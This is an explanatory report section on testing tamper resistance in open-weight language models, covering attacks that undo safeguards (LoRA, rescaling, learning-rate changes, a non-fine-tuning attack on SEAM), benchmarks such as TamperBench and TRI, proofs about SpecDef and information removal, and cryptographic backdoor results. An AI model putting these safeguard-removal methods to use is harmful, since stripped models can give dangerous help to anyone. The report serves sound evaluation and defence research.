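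A low score before an attack doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and had people read its full answers, it scored above 45%. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology.

Averages can hide a failure too. In the biology tests, 20 of TAR's 28 adversaries used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and LoRA broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model scoring 28% and two bring it to 60%, the average is about 30%, which looks like success even though an attacker can get 60%.

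### When the real attacker differs from the simulated one

A developer who trains a model against a simulated attacker and then tests it with a similar one will tend to get a flattering result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, measured how flattering. They tested four defences, mainly on image models. In most of the experiments, the defence was supposed to stop an image generator from learning to imitate a particular artist. They fine-tuned a protected and an unprotected model and compared how closely each imitated the artist:

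protection = 100 × (unprotected model's score − protected model's score) ÷ unprotected model's score

Zero means the defence had no effect, and a negative number means the protected model learned the style better. The table shows two of the defences and two of the five artists.

| Defence and artist | Attacker as expected | Different images and descriptions | Ten times the learning rate | Rescaled weights |
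|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Thomas Kinkade | 18 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan | 24 | −2 | 4 | 13 |
| CLAMP, Thomas Kinkade | 31 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| CLAMP, Kelly McKernan | 37 | 32 | 24 | 17 |

None of these changes requires much from the attacker. Rescaling, as in the experiment on filtered language models, doesn't change the model's outputs. CLAMP's developers designed it to last for thousands of steps, and it kept most of its protection in some cases, such as McKernan's style with different data. A third defence, MIMA, protects several artists at once, but its average fell from 21 to −5 at a higher learning rate.

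Training the defence to expect such changes didn't help much. Li, Wang and colleagues retrained IMMA against five descriptions of each artist's work instead of one, and its protection still fell to between 4 and 13 when the attacker used other descriptions. Preparing the defence for the attacker's learning rate didn't restore the protection either. Imitating a painter is very different from restoring knowledge of viruses, but TAR was similarly sensitive to changes in the attack when tested on language models.

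Even conscientious developers can end up testing a safeguard against attacks they have already adjusted it to survive. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, for example, reports adding some attacks to its test list after they had broken earlier versions of TAR. Including them was right, but only attacks that the developers haven't seen can show whether the protection extends any further.

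Tests limited to fine-tuning also miss easier attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used no fine-tuning and raised the share of harmful requests answered by a model with a defence called SEAM from 2% to 73%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in other protected models.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, the toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, makes the search for good attack settings part of the test. It includes six kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data, two on harmless data to represent accidents, and one attack on the model's internal signals. For each pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tries 40 combinations of settings.

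A scoring program then rates the tampered model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. TamperBench keeps the most harmful result among versions that are still useful, meaning that their score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, has fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the exam score from 59% to 18%.

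All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One variety of fine-tuning was the most effective attack against 14 models, so a tester who used only that variety would have understated the danger of the other seven. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only 18% of the exam questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

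Size gave no protection in a smaller trial. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples, with a search of 30 combinations.

Hossain and colleagues also show that a defence's measured effectiveness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. With tuned settings, the Booster defence cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weak attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster and TAR in that experiment. Booster might therefore help a company that trains on customer data containing a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't hinder a determined attacker.

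The usefulness condition is a little imprecise, so chance can decide a borderline case. It allows a model that starts at 45% to fall by 4.5 points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 exam questions, and chance alone typically moves a score on a test of that length by about 2 points.

A more important limit is that these results measure harm, not cost. They show that tampering works within 40 tries, but not the price of the cheapest success. A tester could find this by recording the price of every trial. If one run costs 50 cents, the full 40-run search costs $20, and an attacker who starts without good settings may have to pay for much of it. The published tests also cover only refusals, so they give no figure for restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out.

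### The tamper resistance integral

A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to tamper with than one that fails at step 50, even if the two end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure a model throughout an attack. Their tamper resistance integral (TRI) combines two quantities at each step t:

safety(t) = 1 − share of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly

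capability(t) = average share answered correctly on three general exams

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

T is the length of the attack, which was 500 steps, with a measurement every 100 steps. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run (the integral divided by T).

Suppose a safeguard holds a model's WMDP-Bio score at 25% for the first 200 steps, then fails, and the score is 70% for the remaining 300. Safety averages (200 × 0.75 + 300 × 0.30) ÷ 500 = 0.48. If capability stays at 0.7, the TRI is about 0.34. A model with no safeguard that is weak at biology and scores 50% throughout has a TRI of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so it ranks above the safeguarded model.

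Something like this may have happened in the real ranking of eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without a special defence, ranked first with a score of 0.358. An undefended Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.316, and TAR came last at 0.145. TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

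The TRI also falls when an attack wrecks the model. That is a loss for an honest user who ruins a model by accident while fine-tuning it, but an attacker left with a useless model has failed. Yet a defence that made every tampering attempt end that way would get a poor score.

The biggest drawback of using TRI to test a cost claim is that the attack is small. With the settings Dahlgren and Muhamed used, 500 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters process about 8 million tokens, which takes 55 cents of chip time at the prices used earlier. A developer can't infer from a high TRI whether the safeguard would survive an attacker with $10 to spend.

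Plotting the attacker's success against the money spent would be more useful. Kuo and colleagues come close to this with their attack on SEAM, counting a request as answered if any of the settings they tried worked. On one set of harmful requests, a single random choice of settings got answers to 4%, 20 choices to 49%, and all 96 to 96%. But after they compared the choices on a separate set of requests, the best one alone got answers to 84%.

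### What a checkable claim must state

TAR's developers were more specific than most about what their defence was for. They assumed an attacker with "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps", who would not use a significant fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Those limits are far apart. For the invented model with 10 billion parameters, 500 steps cost less than a dollar and pretraining costs $167,000. A reader can't tell from the claim whether the defence would withstand an attacker who spends $100.

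To be checkable, a cost claim has to state:

- what counts as success, including the test, the score and the number of runs allowed;
- how much of its general ability the tampered model must keep;
- which families of attack the testers tried and which they left out;
- the total budget for chips, labour and data, with failed runs included;
- who attacked, what they knew about the defence and how the developer paid them;
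- the date, since prices fall and new methods appear.

Here is how such a claim might read for an invented Model M:

Between 1 October and 30 November 2026, two outside teams tried to restore the virology knowledge that the developer had filtered out of Model M, which has 10 billion parameters. The developer gave them a full description of the filter and paid a fixed fee plus a bonus for success. An attack succeeded if, in at least one of five runs, the model scored within two points of an otherwise identical unfiltered model on 500 unpublished virology questions and lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. The teams tried full fine-tuning, LoRA, rescaling and changes to internal signals, but not training on another model's answers. They spent $60,000 in total, with $20,000 for chips, $30,000 for 300 hours of labour and $10,000 for data. One attack succeeded, after the teams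 had spent $38,000. Repeating it with the same data and settings would cost $600. As of 30 November 2026, the developer knew of no cheaper attack.

This gives an upper bound of $38,000 for someone who starts with nothing and $600 for someone who gets hold of the data and settings. Anyone can refute the claim's last sentence by producing a cheaper attack that meets the same conditions. The claim does not show that removal costs at least $38,000, and the developer shouldn't advertise it as if it did.

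### How other fields rate the cost of an attack

Qi and colleagues compare claims about tamper resistance to the ratings on safes. A safe rated TL-15 by Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, counting only the time the tools are in use on the safe. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A developer could make a similar claim, for example that a safeguard withstood two experts who spent 200 working hours and $20,000 of computing time on fine-tuning.

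A 15-minute delay is less useful for a model than for a safe. A shop's alarm may bring the police in ten minutes, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a model at home. A burglar who opens one safe also gets only what is in it, while a person who strips the safeguards from one copy of a model can give the result to everybody.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, covers more kinds of effort. Its evaluators add up points for five aspects of an attack. The table applies the standard scale to an attack like the weekend experiment on Evo 2.

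| Aspect of the attack | Possible points | Weekend attack on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 3 (proficient) |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity to reach the product | 0 to 10 | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 0 (standard) |

The total of 4 falls in the lowest band, which runs up to 9. An attack on a bank card can score points for requiring confidential design documents or a specialised laboratory. With open weights, the attacker has the whole product and can rent the equipment, so only time and expertise add many points. An attack would reach the "high" band, which starts at 20, only if it took a single expert more than four months.

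Smart card evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This distinction also works very well for open-weight models. In the claim for Model M, finding the attack costs $38,000 and repeating it costs $600.

A failed attack proves little, and neither safe ratings nor attack points solve that problem. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by its "cost to break", the market price of finding a new flaw in it. He suggested that a company show this price by offering a standing reward. If the company offers $100,000 to anyone who breaks its product and nobody collects, that is some evidence that breaking it costs more than $100,000. This is better evidence than a failed test because the reward draws on the ideas of everyone who might want the money, including people the company has never heard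 of.

An unclaimed reward is evidence, but not proof, that removing the safeguards is expensive. Someone who expects a one-in-five chance of winning will put in at most about $20,000 of work for a $100,000 prize, so the unclaimed reward supports a cost floor nearer to $20,000 than $100,000. People also have to know about the offer and believe the company will pay. Those with a more profitable use for the attack won't come forward.

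Rewards for finding flaws suit software because the company can fix the flaw and renew the offer, but a developer can't patch weights that other people have already downloaded. A reward offered after release might teach the developer something useful for the next model, but it would also pay people to break the current one. The developer therefore has to offer the reward before release, to chosen attackers working on its own machines. Fewer attackers can take part under those conditions, so the test provides weaker evidence.

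A developer could avoid part of this problem by testing the method on a harmless subject. For example, it could use the same method to filter medicine out of a separate model, publish the weights and offer the reward to everybody. If nobody claimed the reward, that would be some evidence that the method works, but it wouldn't show whether virology is easier to restore than medicine.

### Plans made in advance and attacks that never finish

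Developers and attackers can both bias a test after seeing early results. A developer can stop funding attacks while the safeguard still holds, and an attacker can leave failed runs out of the reported cost. Pre-registration, or publishing the test plan before work begins, makes both practices easier to notice.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sets out such a plan for the related problem of measuring how much effort it takes to bring models of different sizes up to a fixed standard of safety. Before starting, researchers would specify the tests, targets, models, sample sizes, statistical methods and stopping rules. They would also specify how to handle departures from the plan and what would count as an undetermined result. In Canale's pilot, the results for two of the four risks were undetermined.

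Most of this would transfer to tampering, except that the plan should not fix the attacks in advance. Doing so would rule out the best ones, because Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR only after seeing how the defence worked. The plan should set the budget and the standard of success, include a promise to report every run, and leave the attackers free to change their methods.

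The plan must also specify how to count an attack that runs out of money before succeeding. Canale treats a target that a model never meets as "right-censored", a statistical term for a value known only to exceed some limit. If three attacks succeed at $200, succeed at $800 and stop without success at $5,000, the third attack's cost is recorded as "more than $5,000". Leaving it out gives an average of $500, while entering it as $5,000 gives $2,000, which is only a lower bound on the average.

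None of that matters much for a decision about this one model, because an attacker would choose the $200 method. Censoring matters more when researchers estimate how the cost grows with model size. Suppose removal costs $200 on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the attack on one with 70 billion is stopped at $2,000 before it succeeds. Treating $2,000 as the cost gives an exponent k of exactly 1, but the result shows only that k is above 1 for that attack. If researchers drop the unfinished attack instead, they lose their only information about the larger model. Budgets are most likely to run out on larger models, so mishandling unfinished attacks would distort the trend at the sizes that matter most for release.

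## Mathematical lower bounds on tampering cost

A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has tried, so it could in principle establish the minimum effort that tampering requires, which testing can't do. So far, no proof has established a useful minimum for a large language model. Researchers have tried making released weights slow to train and removing the dangerous information from them, and in both cases they proved that the approach isn't enough by itself. Cryptographers have been much more successful at making attacks difficult, but few people have applied their methods to open weights.

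### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the effort that a stated family of attacks needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines it precisely for fine-tuning. The definition describes an attack by the weights it trains, the training algorithm and the size of the steps. The attack succeeds once the model's loss on the harmful task falls to a chosen level. A certificate takes something measurable about the released weights and turns it into a number that satisfies:

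certified number of updates ≤ updates needed by the fastest attack in the family

If a family contains three attacks that need 400, 250 and 90 updates, no valid certificate for that family can exceed 90. If somebody then invents a 20-update attack outside the family, the certificate is still true, but the developer can no longer use it to judge how many updates it takes to remove the safeguards.

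A developer can certify a very large lower bound by considering only a narrow family of attacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that no number of gradient-descent steps changes it. Gradient descent is the basic method of fine-tuning, so the certified number of updates is infinite for attackers who use only that method on the rewritten network. But an attacker could train a different network to copy the model's outputs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

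A lower bound on the number of updates also has to be converted into money. For the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model, an update on 2,000 tokens costs about a sixtieth of a cent at the prices used earlier. A certificate for 10,000 such updates would therefore guarantee a cost of at least $1.67, and a guarantee of $5 million would have to cover 30 billion updates. The definition also excludes any work the attacker does on the weights before training starts, so a certificate of total cost would have to add that work separately.

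### Making every step tiny

Fine-tuning overshoots if its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. In a valley with curvature L, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance from the bottom as follows:

new distance = (1 − ηL) × old distance

With L = 10 and η = 0.3, the factor is −2, so the weights jump from 1 to −2, then to 4 and then to −8. Training like this destroys the model, so the attacker has to keep η below 2/L.

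The same learning rate also applies in directions with low curvature, where it slows the attacker down. Suppose the harmful task requires movement in a direction with a curvature of 1. Even with η just below 2/L, getting nine-tenths of the way there takes 11 steps if the steepest curvature, L, is 10, and about 11,500 if it is 10,000. These step counts are lower bounds for this simple landscape and a single fixed learning rate that keeps training stable, but an attacker who could use a separate learning rate for each direction would need only one step.

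Rosati and colleagues looked for ways to exploit this in their February 2026 paper, and settled on curvature after rejecting two other ways of slowing training. The first was to leave the model at a point that gradient descent can't escape, but such points are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. The second was to move the weights far from those the attacker wants, which hasn't worked because a pretrained model starts close to good solutions for many tasks.

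SpecDef modifies the network's weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a chosen factor, α, and adds a layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. The outputs stay the same, but the curvature rises. An attacker can respond with smaller steps, but below a certain size they are lost to rounding in the chip's arithmetic.

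The developer runs SpecDef once, before release. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it changed scores on general exams by no more than about a point.

Rosati and colleagues then attacked a Llama model whose biology knowledge ELM had suppressed. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the WMDP-Bio score above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates wrecked the model within about a dozen steps, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at least doubled. The WMDP-Bio score stayed near 20%.

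Training algorithms that correct for curvature also failed when α was high enough. Muon, the most successful of them, still ruined the model when α was 100,000. However, a small α can help the attacker, because steeper slopes speed up training as long as training remains stable. At one learning rate, Muon needed an average of 316 steps on the model without SpecDef and 140 with α at 1,000, although the runs varied widely.

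SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, so honest users would also have a reason to undo it.

### What an informed attacker pays

The same paper proves a limit on this kind of defence. An attacker who understands it can make the model k times as large and reduce the factor to its k-th root:

remaining factor = α^(1/k)

If α is a million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, tripling reduces it to 100, and a model six times as large leaves only 10. To bring α down to a tolerable level c, the attacker therefore needs:

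k = ln(α) ÷ ln(c)

If training works normally once the factor is 10, each tenfold increase in α forces the attacker to enlarge the model by only one more multiple of its original size. Lengthening a password, by contrast, multiplies the attacker's work.

The developer also can't raise α indefinitely. The largest number that common chip formats can store is about 3 × 10^38, and by this formula a factor that large would require a model about 38 times the original size. Even if the cost rose in proportion to model size, a seven-cent attack would still cost less than $3.

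Experiments roughly agree with the theory. Rosati and colleagues protected every layer of a model with 360 million parameters. To undo the protection, an attacker needed a model about 4 times as large when α was 100,000, 6 times as large at 1 million and 10 times as large at 10 million. The last increase is larger than the simple formula predicts. But the time for each training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so the attacker's running time less than tripled.

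The paper also proves that, under common assumptions about a network's components and data, a developer can raise curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices. The limit on SpecDef therefore applies much more widely, and a more sophisticated version of the method would face the same attack.

It is still unknown whether a developer could slow training without relying on convergence rates. Rosati and colleagues suggest combining their method with others to make the enlargement more expensive, but they don't expect this to stop a state actor.

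The positive half of the argument also has a gap. For general landscapes, the paper uses classical formulas that give a number of steps sufficient for training to succeed. Training could succeed in fewer, so the formulas don't guarantee that it will be slow, which is the objection Nguyen and colleagues raised about condition numbers. So even against an attacker who doesn't enlarge the model, SpecDef's evidence comes partly from experiments and is not a complete certificate for a language model.

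### Removing the information

A developer might hope for a simpler guarantee, that relearning dangerous information must take a long time once it has been removed from the model. Information theory can define "removed" exactly, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A truthful report of how a fair coin landed carries one bit of information about that coin, while a report about a different coin carries none.

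There are two natural ways to apply this to a model:

- For filtering, the measure is how much the released weights reveal about the harmful dataset. If the developer removes the whole dataset before training, and nothing else in training depends on it, the answer is zero.
- For unlearning, the measure is how much the model's internal signals or outputs reveal about the right answers to harmful questions. Zero means that nobody could do better than guessing from those signals, however cleverly they read them.

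*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which Domenic Rosati also led, shows that neither measure can support a general certificate. A certificate based only on information must give the same number to every model with the same amount of information. A fast attack on one such model therefore limits that number for all of them.

The rescaling that sped up attacks on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model is one example, because it changed no information. A similar change to a tiny language model that had undergone unlearning cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though this was a single pair of runs.

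### The same information, different recovery times

A model with one weight, θ, is enough to show the difference between information and recovery time. It outputs θ for every input, and its loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². Training starts at θ = 0 and uses ten examples. Nine are safe and have label 0. The tenth is harmful and has label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway towards the current label. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine safe examples halve its effect nine times, and θ ends at about 0.001 or −0.001. In both cases the sign of θ reveals Y, so θ carries one full bit of information about the label. If the developer filters out the harmful example, θ stays at 0 and carries no information about Y.

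Now an attacker trains the model on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1, so each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to Y. The attack succeeds once it gets within 0.1 of Y.

| Harmful example | Final weight | Information about Y | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of ten | ±0.5 | 1 bit | 16 |
| First of ten | about ±0.001 | 1 bit | 22 |
| Filtered out | 0 | none | 22 |

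The first two models take different times to recover even though they hold the same information, and the last two take the same time even though one holds all the information and the other holds none. An attacker who raised the learning rate to 0.95 would need only one step for any of the three models.

The paper also tested the effect of order on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers placed the same amount of target material at different points in a stream of other training text. Recovery tended to be faster when the material came later. They didn't measure the information in those models, so the exact claim about equal information applies only to the mathematical example.

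### Zero information, undone in one step

In the example above, an attacker with a low learning rate still needed 22 steps to restore the filtered label. The next example removes that delay. The input X is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is X itself. The model multiplies X by a weight, a, so it is always right when a = 1. The developer releases it with a = 0.

The released model outputs 0 for every input, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its loss on the harmful task is ½(a − 1)², and the slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, after which the model answers every question correctly.

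The same example works for filtering. If a developer trains a separate part of the model on safe data and never changes a, the released weights do not depend on the harmful dataset. Both information measures are then zero, but recovery still takes one step and does not affect the model's useful work. A universal certificate based on information alone can therefore guarantee no more than one update against any family of attacks that includes this one.

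Recovery is fast because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to stop multiplying it by zero. Something similar can happen in a real model that has general knowledge but no specific training in a subject. In the paper's experiment with a tiny language model, the version that had never seen the target task learned it in about 75 steps, while a network with random weights hadn't learned it after 1,000.

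How the developer removes the information can matter more than how much is left. For example, a model that outputs a × b × X will always output zero if a is set to 0 and b to 1, or if both are set to 0. One gradient step fully restores the first version, but gradient descent never changes the second, because the slope of the loss is zero in every direction at those weights. This resistance holds only against an attacker who starts gradient descent from exactly those weights, since changing either one slightly makes the slope nonzero.

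Filtering and unlearning may still be useful, since either can leave the model further from the harmful task or make its weights harder to train. But the theorem shows that, if we know nothing else about the model, we cannot conclude that recovery must be slow just because no information remains.

### Bounds that are still possible

A certificate would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at each step, throughout the attack. That limit depends on the slope, the allowed learning rates and how they interact as the weights change. It would also have to hold for the fastest equivalent form of the model that an attacker could reach with little compute. The October paper proves a related result, but it gives a number of steps sufficient for the attacker to succeed, while a certificate needs a number below which every attack in the family fails. Nobody has such a bound for a large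 model.

A bound could also count the new data an attacker needs. The advantage of this kind of bound is that it doesn't depend on how the attacker trains. If a model contains no trace of certain facts and can't infer them, the attacker has to get them from outside the model, even if they retrain it from scratch.

Suppose a filter removes a million such facts, and each takes 20 bits to specify. The attacker has to supply at least 20 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the attacker needs around 1.2 million tokens. Training the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model on them once costs about 10 cents.

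So the broadest guarantee also gives a very low bound, unless the data is expensive to obtain. A secret laboratory dataset might be, and the bound would then support Righetti and colleagues' view that scarce data could be a strong bottleneck. Facts in published papers add almost nothing to the bound. The developer would also have to prove that the model can't infer the missing facts from what it has already learned, which is difficult for a real scientific subject.

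### Why cryptography does better

Security in cryptography also usually depends on how much computation an attack requires. A modern cipher might use a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for honest users.

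These figures assume that no shortcut exists, which cryptographers generally can't prove. For many systems they prove a weaker result, called a reduction, showing that anyone who could break the system could also solve a certain mathematical problem. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the problem is hard. People trust such assumptions because experts have publicly tried to disprove them for years and failed.

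Even this kind of trust can be misplaced. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The two companies also announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which both companies plan to adopt in their own systems by mid-2027.

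A few months earlier, researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither result affects systems in use.

Tamper resistance has a worse record. Its defences are a few years old at most, and several failed as soon as outsiders changed the learning rate or the order of the data. A developer also can't replace weights that other people have already copied, whereas users of a weak cipher can switch to a better one.

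*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that a complete cryptographic break is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A subtle improvement is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but the proof remains "highly sensitive" to the wording of the theorem, which experts often have to check. Similarly, software could confirm that the proof in a tampering certificate is valid, but somebody would still have to judge whether the family of attacks in the theorem resembles what real attackers do.

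### Attempts to use cryptography for open weights

The closest attempt to bring these methods to the release of weights comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. They studied schemes in which a developer publishes an altered form of the weights that people can run, while keeping the original weights secret. Following the custom in cryptography, they define security as a game:

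1. The developer trains a model, transforms its weights and publishes the result.
2. The attacker receives the published version and tries to reconstruct the original.
3. The attacker wins if the reconstruction is close enough.

A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning the security game. In two stricter games, the attacker wins by running the model with less computation than the developer intended or by identifying which of two original models a release came from, respectively.

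Yang and colleagues applied the definitions to TaylorMLP, a scheme that hides part of the weights and makes the published model up to about eight times slower. Its developers had claimed without proof that fine-tuning the published version was infeasible. Yang and colleagues recovered more than 99.7% of the hidden weights in each of six models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The most expensive attack took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics card and cost 22 cents.

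They recommend that future schemes come with a reduction to a widely accepted hard problem and thorough testing by attackers, but they don't offer a scheme that meets this standard. Their definitions also concern a developer's ownership more than safety, since none of the three games tests whether an attacker can restore a guarded ability. A scheme could hide the original weights perfectly even if the published version is easy to fine-tune.

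Obfuscation comes closer to tamper resistance. It means rewriting a program so that nobody can understand it but it still does the same thing. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) suggests that obfuscation could stop people from using parts of a network as a starting point for other tasks, as fine-tuning does. But the known methods with cryptographic proofs are far too slow for a large language model, and anyone who could run an obfuscated model could still train another model on its answers. Another approach that Rosati and colleagues mention as worth exploring is functional encryption, which lets a user compute one permitted function of encrypted data and learn nothing else.

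Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptographic assumptions to prove a result about a different problem, hidden backdoors in neural networks. A dishonest company could train a model with a backdoor that lets it change the model's decisions by making tiny changes to the input. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that finding the backdoor is as hard as solving problems that cryptographers already believe to be hard. This works because the company keeps a secret key. An ordinary open-weight release has no such secret, since users receive everything they need to run and train the model.

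A developer without a secret would need an assumption about the difficulty of training, such as that nobody can teach a given harmless subject to a model of a given size for less than a certain sum. Outsiders could spend years openly trying to disprove that assumption, and the developer would then have to prove that restoring the guarded subject is at least as hard. The certified cost could never exceed that of the cheapest known way to teach the harmless subject. For a subject that makes up a thousandth of the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model's training text, that is at most $167.
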